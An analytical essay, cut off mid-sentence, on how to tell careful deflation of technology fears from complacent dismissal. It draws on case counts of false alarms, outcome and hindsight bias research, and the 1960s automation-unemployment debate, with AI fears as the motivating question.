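# Careful deflation and complacent dismissal of technology fears: what told them apart, and what that means for AI

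## What counts as deflation, dismissal and false alarm

A technology fear is a public warning that a new technology or social change will do serious harm. People have given such warnings about automation, immigration, nuclear weapons, asbestos, leaded petrol and the burning of coal and oil, and now give them about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people responded by calculating the danger and showed that it was much smaller than the public believed. Others told the public not to worry and turned out to be badly wrong. Both groups said that people were exaggerating, so it is hard to tell them apart before the outcome is known.

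Research on this subject is spread across separate fields. Environmental agencies have compiled histories of warnings that governments ignored. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgment of earlier decisions, and social scientists have catalogued the arguments people use against climate science. These fields do not share a vocabulary, and even common words such as "sceptic" and "false alarm" mean different things to different authors.

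### The five claims in a fear

A fear usually reaches the public as a single claim, but it combines five, about whether a harm exists, how large it is, when it will arrive, what causes it, and what should be done about it. A critic can refute one of these without refuting the others.

Suppose a country's schools buy desks made with a new glue. A journalist writes that the solvent in the glue will give 4,000 pupils asthma within five years and that the government should ban the glue. The journalist reached that figure by applying the 2% asthma rate among factory workers who handle the glue to the 200,000 pupils who sit at the desks. A chemist then measures the air and finds that the solvent's concentration in classrooms is a hundredth of the factory's. If risk falls in proportion to dose, the expected number of cases is 40. She has refuted the journalist's estimate of the number of cases,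 but she hasn't shown that the glue is harmless, that the cases will come later than the journalist said, that something else causes them, or that a ban would be a mistake. Forty sick children might well justify a ban if a safer glue costs the same.

Other critics could attack other claims. A doctor who traced the factory cases to wood dust would refute the claim about cause, and with it the argument for banning the glue, but the workers would still have asthma. How much a refutation damages the rest of the argument depends on which of the five claims it refutes. If the harm does not exist, the other four claims fail too, but if only the date is wrong, the other four are unaffected. People probably overrate refutations of the date more than any other kind, since a harm that misses its date is easy to mistake for one that will never come.

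Scholars of the climate dispute have long split doubt along similar lines. Capstick and Pidgeon (2013) describe how the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf separated doubt that the world is warming, that people cause the warming, and that it does harm. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) sorts claims from thousands of paragraphs by conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs under five headings: it's not happening, it's not us, it's not bad, solutions won't work, and climate science or scientists are unreliable. The first four match existence, cause, size and remedy, and none covers timing. The fifth matches no part of the fear, because it concerns the people who report the harm. According to *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025), it became a major theme later than the others, after disputes such as the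 "Climategate" affair. Such an attack may be fair if the scientists have been dishonest, but it gives a reader no figure, date or cause to replace theirs.

### Deflation, dismissal, scepticism and denial

A deflationary analysis is a checkable argument that a feared harm is smaller, later or less likely than claimed, or has a different cause. The chemist's work is one, and anyone can repeat her measurement or dispute her assumption about dose.

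A head teacher at one of the schools says that parents made the same fuss about whiteboards and nothing came of it. This is a complacent dismissal, which means rejecting a fear without doing the checks that could have shown it was right. He may be correct about the glue. His remark is even the start of an argument, since the base rate, meaning how often warnings of a given kind have proved true, is real evidence. But he has not counted the warnings or looked at anything that would distinguish a dangerous glue from a safe one.

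A motivated dismissal is a rejection shaped by what its author, employer or allies want to be true. The desk manufacturer's consultant is the most likely example. Someone with a motive can still be careful. The manufacturer might hire the chemist herself, and her measurement would be as accurate as before, but readers would have good reason to ask what she left out. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), reports that leaked documents show some companies deliberately recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. Alarms can be motivated too, since a campaigner or a firm that sells safer desks may want the glue to be dangerous.

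Ordinary scepticism is more modest than any of these. The sceptic asks for evidence and withholds belief until someone supplies it. A person can hold this attitude without having found anything out. People also use the word "scepticism" loosely. Capstick and Pidgeon note that in the climate debate it is often unclear what the word covers beyond a shorthand for disengagement or disbelief. Ellerton (2019), writing after the Guardian changed its style from climate "sceptic" to climate "denier", insists that sceptics have to earn the name.

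Denial means rejecting the evidence once it has been gathered. McKee and Diethelm (2010), in *How the growth of denialism undermines public health*, apply the term to groups whose views contradict the available evidence, and they connect it with confirmation bias, the habit of seeking information that fits one's beliefs and avoiding information that doesn't. A complacent claim can therefore become denial as evidence accumulates. Saying "There is nothing wrong with the glue" is complacent in the first year, when nobody has looked, but it is denial in the twentieth if clinics have filled with people the glue has harmed.

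People fight over the word "denial" because it implies that the question is settled. Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, wrote an essay on "the rise of AI denialism", and the linguist Emily Bender answered in her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that people who oppose AI are refusing its promoters' premise and actively fighting the project. The political scientist Yascha Mounk takes the opposite side in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, where he holds that AI will divide history in two and that too many people refuse to see it. The label settles little here, because someone can agree with Mounk that AI is momentous and still dispute the size and date of a particular harm, disagreeing about two of the five claims and accepting the rest.

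### False positives and false negatives

In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, Shrader-Frechette defines a false positive as wrongly asserting a harmful effect and a false negative as wrongly denying one. Researchers with uncertain data often cannot minimise both. Shrader-Frechette argues that avoiding false positives seems the better policy in pure science, but that this may change where people's welfare depends on the result.

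Regulators act on alarms, so for them a false positive includes needless action. Hansen and Tickner count a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95%, that the risk was not there. Other authors have counted any worry that they themselves judge unfounded. The claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer can count as a false alarm on this looser usage, but it fails Hansen and Tickner's test because no government acted on it. A wide definition of false positive can include both an alarm about an unreal harm and any action that follows from it, provided that anyone who quotes a count says which kind it measures.

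The strict test requires good evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of harm. Hansen and Tickner keep a separate category, "the jury is still out", for cases where nobody has such evidence. A fear can also be partly wrong. If 40 pupils fall ill, the journalist was right that a harm existed but wrong about its size by a factor of a hundred. One of the five claims is false more often than the whole fear is.

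### Good reasoning and good results

A careful person can be wrong and a careless one right. Crossing the quality of the reasoning with the outcome gives four cells, which the glue story can fill:

| | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful reasoning** | The chemist predicts 40 cases, and about 40 appear. | The chemist predicts 40 cases, and thousands appear, because children react to doses that adults tolerate. |
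| **Careless reasoning** | The head teacher shrugs, and nobody falls ill. | The head teacher shrugs, and thousands fall ill. |

Alarms can be classified in the same way, by whether the reasoning was careful and whether the conclusion was right. The journalist applied a figure from factories to classrooms without checking whether the doses were similar. If thousands did fall ill, the article would be right but careless, like a dismissal that was correct by luck.

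Decision analysts use this table for all kinds of choices. In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto calls its cells a deserved win, a bad beat, dumb luck and just deserts. He thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people reward it before anyone notices the flaw in the process.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. On a scale from -3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and -0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. In *Outcomes Affect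 Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

Baron and Hershey allow two cases in which an outcome is fair evidence about reasoning. First, when nobody can find out what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a hint of bad judgment. Second, people can learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions, as they can learn the share of red cards in an unfamiliar deck by drawing repeatedly. A single failed reassurance about one technology provides very little of this second kind of evidence.

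Drawing a lesson from past reassurances requires all four kinds of case: careful and right, careful and wrong, careless and right, and careless and wrong. Suppose there were 100 reassurances, 50 careful and 50 careless, and that 45 of the careful ones and 35 of the careless ones proved right. Many careless ones prove right because many fears come to nothing whatever anyone says about them. A historian who collects only the careful successes and the careless failures has 60 cases, and in all of them care goes with being right. In the full set, 90% of the careful reassurances are right, against 70% of the careless ones. Care is still worth having, since it cuts errors from 15 to 5, but the pattern is far weaker than the collection suggested. If only 35 of the careful reassurances had proved right, care would have made no difference, yet it would still go with being right in all 50 of the historian's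 cases.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the first experiments on it. Participants read a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible endings. Some were first told which ending was "true", although Fischhoff had assigned the endings at random. One group that was not told an ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, participants gave an ending a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told the ending also changed which facts they thought important, and most of them did not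 notice its influence.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failed ones. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an overall effect of 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the successful replication. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain for invented or remote stories.

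Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested more directly how people judge past precautions. They asked 76 students about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood costing $1 million. The operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Of the students asked to decide before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those told that the flood had happened, 56.9% held the city responsible for not hiring one. Some of this second group also heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no difference. The successful remedies that Kamin and Rachlinski cite required participants to write down reasons why things might have gone otherwise.

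Anyone reading an old reassurance about asbestos faces the same trouble as those students, and can take the same precaution by listing what the speaker knew at the time and how things could have turned out differently. The reader is looking for a marker, which is a feature of the argument that is visible before anyone knows the outcome and helps tell sound deflation from dismissal.

For some fears, even the outcome doesn't show who was right. Fischhoff points out that if someone had put the chance of nuclear war during the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%, nobody could prove them wrong. Only an estimate of 100% would certainly have been mistaken. For one-off catastrophes, the right-or-wrong columns of the table stay blank unless the catastrophe happens, and a critic can judge only the reasoning.

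### The cases and their limits

The record of past alarms supplies a base rate, and six groups of cases supply the detail. Each answers one question:

- Automation and jobs in the 1960s: did the fear predict anything that people could check at the time?
- Immigration forecasts in Europe: what changes when forecasters state their assumptions?
- Atmospheric ignition, particle colliders and computers' use of electricity: when can a calculated limit settle a fear?
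- Asbestos: when does a lack of evidence of harm mean little?
- Leaded petrol: who has to prove what, and what happens in the meantime?
- Climate warnings from 1979 to 1983: how can someone accept the science and still wave away its consequences?

Choosing cases by their known outcomes is a weak method that can bias a collection, as the European Environment Agency's histories show. The first volume, published in 2001, contained only false negatives, so a reader who knew risk only from that volume would conclude that warnings are always right. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. The editor and a board of advisers picked the topics for the second volume, and most of its authors had long been involved in the subjects they wrote about.

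The six groups above have a similar defect, since they are famous because people know how they ended, and nobody drew them at random. Six groups are also too few to estimate a rate. They can show which step of an argument went wrong, and a clear exception among them can rule out a proposed marker. They are least informative about careless reassurances that came true, which few historians record, and about fears whose harm would take decades to appear, because the outcomes of many of those are still unknown.

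## How often past alarms proved false

The head teacher who compared the glue to the whiteboards made an argument that people now often make about AI. Kitson (2026) writes in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* that any new technology brings an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic". In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" to the present worry. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in nearly 7,000 words, and Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that he likened the fear of AI to a "moral panic".

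Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. People have greeted new technologies with fear again and again.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. The fear of AI is a fear of the same kind.

People who cite past false alarms conclude that the fear of AI is probably wrong too. They can't conclude that it is certainly wrong, because some past fears came true. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that even the weaker conclusion requires a count. He argues that one harmless case, such as coffee, proves almost nothing, since everybody already knew that some fears come to nothing. People who make the argument have to show that false alarms outnumber the warnings people wrongly ignored, and Alexander doubts that anybody has done so or could. Researchers have made two partial counts, and neither supports the argument as much as its users assume.

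### Fears that faded without an answer

The first premise is solid, at least for media and children. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben traces worries about new media back to ancient Greek complaints about writing, and describes 18th-century alarm about "reading mania" among novel readers. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied, aged 6 to 16, were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Similar alarms followed over comic books, television, video games and social media.

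Orben's account gives much less support to the premise that the fears were wrong. She argues that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases, and that people moved on to worrying about the next technology. A US task force named violent television as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Radio dramas probably did children little harm, but the panic ended because people got used to radio, which is poor evidence that it was safe.

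Collections of old fears also contain entries that do not belong there. Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng both praise the Pessimists Archive, a website of old press clippings about feared inventions, and Ng wonders whether warnings of human extinction from AI will one day join them. According to HumanProgress, the entries range from doubt, such as a response to gas lighting in 1809, to alarm. Doubting that an invention will catch on is different from predicting harm. Some entries were also partly right. People who preferred horses to the "automobile terror" misjudged which would last, but road crashes now kill more than a million people a year. The coffee example is weak too, because Alexander points out that kings feared coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people did organise revolutions in them.

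### The 88 alleged false alarms

The most thorough check of claimed false alarms is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which two of the three later summarised in the European Environment Agency's second volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from four publications.

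For each case they looked up the verdict of international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then of national agencies, and read the journals themselves only where neither had reported. They accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it passed the strict test described earlier, which requires both regulatory action and good evidence of safety. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not. They sorted the cases as follows:

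| Category | Cases | Why they put a case here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic considered one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power |
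| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Fighting one risk would create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case passed the strict test | Saccharin |

The most costly of the four false positives was the swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain resembling the flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million vaccinations because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong when Ford made it, since every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. They are more critical of how he reached it. A British team had injected six volunteers with the virus and produced only minor symptoms in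 four of them. One member of the advisory committee had proposed stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not seem to operate in humans. Food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, lost one of its US approvals in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Regulators gave no new approvals until the 1980s, by which time large reviews had found such food safe to eat. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to return and ruin the harvest. The blight returned but did little damage, probably because the weather had changed.

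Only two of the four false positives, saccharin and food irradiation, were fears of a technology, since the flu and the blight are natural diseases.

### How the counting rules change the share

Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found that only four, or 5%, met a strict test for being false. The 5% applies only to the critics' examples, and estimating how often warnings in general prove false would require a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out.

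Even as a measure of the accusations, the 5% depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a false positive. In 1998, for example, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. For a time fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link, and ten of the paper's authors later withdrew their support for the finding. The scare was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but it does not count as a regulatory false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

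Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share to 15 out of 88, or 17%. That is the most this change of rule can add, because a real danger can also go unregulated. One of the 11 alarms was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious pelvic infections.

The 32 undecided cases make a bigger difference. Without them, 15 of 56 cases are false alarms, or 27%. Counting them all as false raises the share to 47 of 88, or 53%. The true figure must be lower than 53%, because the undecided cases include "mad cow disease", whose human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain. But treating none of them as false would be just as wrong, because scientists rarely obtain the evidence of safety that the test requires. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic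 to humans.

The "real risk" label is also disputed. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objects that Hansen and colleagues applied it to highly uncertain risks. He says they treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causal. Under such criteria, he argues, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which would explain why they found so few false positives.

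Acid rain is also hard to classify as either a true or a false alarm. Critics had written that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A US government assessment in 1996 found that most forest ecosystems were not known to have suffered, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk. They are right that harm occurred, but the critics had a point about its size. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that real hazards are seldom black or white. A yes-or-no tally has to treat them as if they were.

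Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish the full list so that others can try. Their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives" is harder to defend, because they collected no comparable sample of false negatives. The volume's other chapters describe many, but its editors chose them. The European Environment Agency, which published the volume, also has a stake in the question. In its *More or less precaution?*, David Gee cites the 88 case histories as evidence for the value of the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof should not delay action against serious harm.

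One of Hansen and Tickner's explanations also weakens their forecast. They suggest that false positives are rare partly because regulators have been anxious to avoid them, and because courts and procedures slow action. If so, the low count comes from a system that seldom acts on uncertain evidence. A system that acted more readily would presumably produce more false positives, though it might still be worth having.

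### Which alarms reach a list

Hansen and Tickner drew 28 of their cases at least partly from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). They judged only two of the 28 to be regulatory false positives and six to be real risks. The council had chosen scares that had drawn wide attention and had reached "closure", and it left out breast implants because that story was unfinished. Its stated purpose was to show how journalists, activists and regulators had manipulated the public.

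People compiling a list like that have no reason to include warnings that came true. Such warnings turn into safety rules, and people stop thinking of them as panics. The Pessimists Archive has the same slant. Its website describes the project as a history of "technophobia and moral panics" and thanks organisations that support it in the name of defending technological progress.

Lists of ignored warnings are biased the other way. People compile them by starting with a known disaster, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, and looking back for those who saw it coming, so they miss people who sounded just as worried about something harmless. The agency's first volume was a list of this kind. Some scares are missing from both kinds of list because they faded before any regulator acted and were not absurd enough for anyone to collect.

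The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided much of this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* by using cases someone else had chosen. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book, before scientists had settled many of them. Resources' review of Mazur's book, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, counts 18 warnings that proved valid and 13 that did not, so 42% were false. If the 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 26% and 59%. They were not random, since Lawless recorded only warnings that became public disputes, and Mazur himself had to judge which ones had proved true. The 42% figure is still the best estimate available here, and it is far too low to support the argument from past panics, since more than half of the warnings were right.

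Mazur also found that heavily publicized warnings were as likely to be valid as those that journalists treated routinely. People's panic is therefore no evidence that they are wrong.

Even a perfect list of past alarms would mislead about fears of human extinction. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, sets the fear of AI beside a century of predicted catastrophes, including Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Such forecasts have a poor record, but a prediction that everyone will die can never appear among the successes, because nobody would be left to record it. Survivors would see no such prediction come true, whether the risk had been tiny or considerable. Predictions of lesser catastrophes do not have this problem, and Alexander names the Second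 World War and AIDS among those that came true.

### Harms that people averted

Many warnings are about harm that will follow unless people act. If people do act, the absence of the harm doesn't show that the warning was wrong. A list that scores warnings by whether the harm occurred will count some of the most useful ones as false alarms.

It is hard to tell whether the alarm over the year-2000 computer bug was false. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900, and engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Either the repairs worked or the danger had been small. People who think the danger was small point to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which spent much less and had no more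 trouble. Comparing those who acted with those who did not is the right test, but it is less decisive than it looks, because the countries that spent little also received corrected versions of software sold worldwide.

The mechanism of the Y2K bug was never in doubt, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened. In 2000, a faulty hospital program in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages, and as a result more than 150 pregnant women received the wrong risk estimate for Down's syndrome. How much damage the repairs prevented elsewhere remains unsettled, so the bug counts as neither a false alarm nor a proven success.

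The evidence on the ozone layer is much better. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Gee notes that Johnson & Johnson dropped CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Scientists had measured the loss of ozone while factories were still making CFCs, and they could trace it to chlorine from those gases. Part of the harm had therefore begun before the remedy took effect, and there is no such evidence for the year-2000 bug. The feared surge in skin cancer did not arrive, so the warning could look like a false alarm if judged by cancers alone, and a book by Joseph Bast and colleagues did put ozone among the 88 alleged cases.

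Claims that a response averted harm need checking too, since any failed alarm could be excused that way. The 1976 flu vaccination campaign, for example, cannot explain why no epidemic came, because the vaccine reached only a fifth of Americans and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

In his essay, Mueller quotes with approval a New York Times editorial which held that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint prevented nuclear war, the people who warned of that war may have helped bring the restraint about. Morgenthau would still be wrong, because he declared that nothing could be done.

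### What a base rate can settle

The base rate of false alarms depends on which past cases are counted as similar to AI, and calling the fear of AI "the same kind" of fear assumes an answer without arguing for it. If AI resembles radio and comic books, the record contains many worries, few of which were ever shown to be right or wrong. By contrast, most of the disputed health warnings that Mazur studied proved right. Fears about AI also differ from one another, since forecasts of unemployment and of human extinction have different precedents.

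The base rate for a chosen reference class is a starting estimate, which evidence about the particular case should then raise or lower. By Mazur's figures, the odds that a warning is valid are 18 to 13, a 58% chance. If a new warning comes with evidence that is three times as common among true warnings as among false ones, the odds rise to 54 to 13, an 81% chance. If the evidence is instead three times as common among false warnings, the odds fall to 18 to 39, a 32% chance.

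A base rate is also not enough to determine what to do. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, the city should have hired a bridge operator if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Even if four in five warnings of a flood that year were false, a warning would mean a 20% chance, so hiring would still have been right. A high rate of false alarms is a reason to prefer precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, because expensive ones can waste large sums, such as the $100 million wasted on swine flu vaccine.

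Base rates matter most when there is no other way to check a warning. Mueller complains that if AI does not wipe out humanity within a decade, people who gave it a 10% chance of doing so will be able to say they were 90% right. As with Fischhoff's example of nuclear war, survival would not show who had been right. When a warning predicts a measurable change by a stated date, critics can check that prediction, which is much better than relying on the fate of older warnings.

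## Checking what a fear predicts: automation and jobs in the 1960s

People who fear a technology often give no date for the harm, or one too distant to wait for. If they believe the cause is already at work, a critic can still check the fear by looking for early effects that should be visible now. For example, if the glue in new school desks were already giving pupils asthma, children in schools with those desks should wheeze more than children in schools without them.

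In the 1960s, many people believed that machines were putting Americans out of work for good, and economists and sociologists checked what that fear predicted. The economist Timothy Taylor writes on his blog, Conversable Economist, that unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and that Time magazine ran an article on "The Automation Jobless". Time's writers admitted that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the recession.

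### The cybernation thesis

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described the automatic machine as the economic equivalent of slave labour and argued that anyone who competes with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves. He predicted a slump that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" (the blog Rough Type reprints the passage), but set no firm date. In the 1960s he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

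In *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) coined that word for the combination of automatic machinery and computers. He looked about twenty years ahead and listed his assumptions, such as continued high military spending. He expected cybernation to displace sales clerks and middle managers as well as factory workers, and to leave untrained teenagers with no jobs to go to. Much of his evidence consisted of striking examples. The Census Bureau needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only 50 in 1960, and automatic lifts had displaced 40,000 operators in New York.

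On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, writers and scientists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a memorandum. They believed that computers and self-regulating machines were creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labour. Since jobs would no longer spread income around, they wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income. Unlike Wiener, the Ad Hoc Committee offered figures that others could check:

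- Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above earlier rates, and would soon grow faster.
- Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% in the 1960s, and raising demand fast enough to use all the available workers had "proved impossible".
- Private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 by its own efforts.

The Committee added that official statistics missed people who had given up looking for work. It put the number who wanted jobs at over 8 million, twice the official count.

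Congress created a commission to study the question in August 1964. One of its fourteen members, the sociologist Daniel Bell, published his own answer before the commission finished.

### Bell's three propositions

Writing in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, Bell complained that people argued about automation by citing spectacular machines when they should have been looking at the whole economy. He divided the thesis into three propositions:

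1. Automation is a radical break from earlier mechanisation in its economic effects.
2. Technological change has been speeding up.
3. High unemployment is the result.

Bell tested the claim of a radical break by asking how far the machines had spread. Ten years after companies began using computers, the journalist Charles Silberman had found no fully automated process in any major American industry. The Department of Labor had studied the 36 largest industries, which employed almost half of all civilian workers. Over the coming decade, it expected no computerisation in 16 of them and only office computers in another six. Computers might control production in the remaining 14, eight of which were already highly mechanised. Bell concluded that the claim was false. His evidence supported that conclusion for about a decade, but it could not rule out a later break.

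Nobody had a direct measure of technological change, so Bell tested the claim that it was speeding up by looking at output per hour worked. In the private economy this had risen by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by about 3% a year since, but the biggest gain, 5.7% a year, was in farming. Bell attributed that gain to surplus farm workers leaving for better-paid factory jobs, which raises the average output of those who stay even without new machines. In manufacturing the rate was only 2.5%. He judged the claim of a speedup unprovable and probably false.

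Bell was too quick to clear technology of any role on the farms. In his introduction to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the new National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, its chairman, Howard Bowen, named the cotton picker and the combine harvester among the causes of the migration to the cities. Bell also didn't answer the Committee's figure of more than 3.5% for growth in output per hour from 1961 to 1963. Most of the answer is in the Commission's figures, which put the trend for 1947 to 1965 at 3.2%. Three slightly better years during a recovery from recession are weak evidence of a revolution, because output per hour usually jumps when firms find work for staff they kept on through a slump.

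Bell argued that there was unemployment because the economy had grown too slowly to employ everyone, and that particular industries had lost workers for reasons that had little to do with automation. Coal had lost customers to oil and gas, and young couples were spending more on their homes and less on clothes. Computers did little damage to jobs in expanding industries. A survey of 1,325,000 federal employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, about one in 800, and that no more than 2% of those displaced had lost their jobs.

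Both sides used the telephone industry as an example. Michael had noted that the Bell System, the national telephone company, handled 50% more calls than ten years earlier with only 10% more staff. He took this as a sign that the service industries would need little labour. Yet the staff had grown, because calls had increased faster than output per worker. Without automatic dialling the company would have hired many more people, but calls would also have cost more, and customers would presumably have made fewer of them.

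### Solow's test

Bell's strongest evidence on unemployment is in a footnote. In the main text, he points out that blaming technology suited both conservatives who opposed public spending and left-wing writers who expected a crisis of capitalism. In the footnote, he admits that this is an ad hominem way to dismiss an argument, and turns to the economist Robert Solow.

Solow (1964), in *The nature and sources of unemployment in the United States*, examined an implication of what economists called the structural thesis, which held that new technology was shutting particular kinds of worker out of the economy. If the thesis were right, unemployment should have become more uneven between groups of workers. Suppose unemployment is 8% among labourers and 2% among managers. A general shortage of demand might raise both rates by half, to 12% and 3%, leaving labourers still four times as likely to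 be unemployed. If machines are replacing labourers, the labourers' rate might rise to 14% while the managers' rate stays at 2%, making labourers seven times as likely to be unemployed.

According to Bell, Solow found that unemployment varied no more between regions in 1960 than in 1950. The distribution of unemployment across occupations and industries had not changed either. This was a good test because the two explanations implied different patterns, and the government had already collected the figures needed to distinguish them.

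This kind of test works only if the critic has correctly identified what the fear predicts. The labour economist Charles Killingsworth, a leading structuralist, thought his opponents had tested a thesis nobody held. In *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, Killingsworth (1979) made this complaint about a 1961 congressional study that had looked for a sudden rise in structural unemployment after mid-1957. He and his allies had described a slow shift in demand from poorly educated workers to highly educated ones. He also thought the official occupational categories were too crude to reveal this shift, an objection that applies to part of Solow's test. As evidence for the shift, he pointed out that unemployment had risen among less-educated workers while it fell among the better educated.

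The Commission later found that as the economy expanded during 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The workers whom Killingsworth expected to benefit least from rising demand had benefited most. He replied that the number of less-educated men with jobs still fell between 1965 and 1969. Both findings can be true, because the supply of such men was shrinking as schooling improved, and a man who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Critics who tested Killingsworth's thesis only against unemployment rates could therefore miss some of the harm, as the Ad Hoc Committee had warned.

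### The unemployment accounting rule

The Commission, whose members included employers, union leaders and academics, reported in February 1966. Bell and Solow were both members, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. But the Commission did turn Bell's argument about slow growth into a rule that anyone could apply.

A country's output equals the number of people at work, times the hours each works, times output per hour. If output per hour rises by 3% and nothing else changes, the country needs 3% fewer workers, near enough. If output rises by 3% as well, employment stays the same. But the labour force also grows, and its new members need jobs, while shorter hours spread the same work among more people. Unemployment therefore stays level only if

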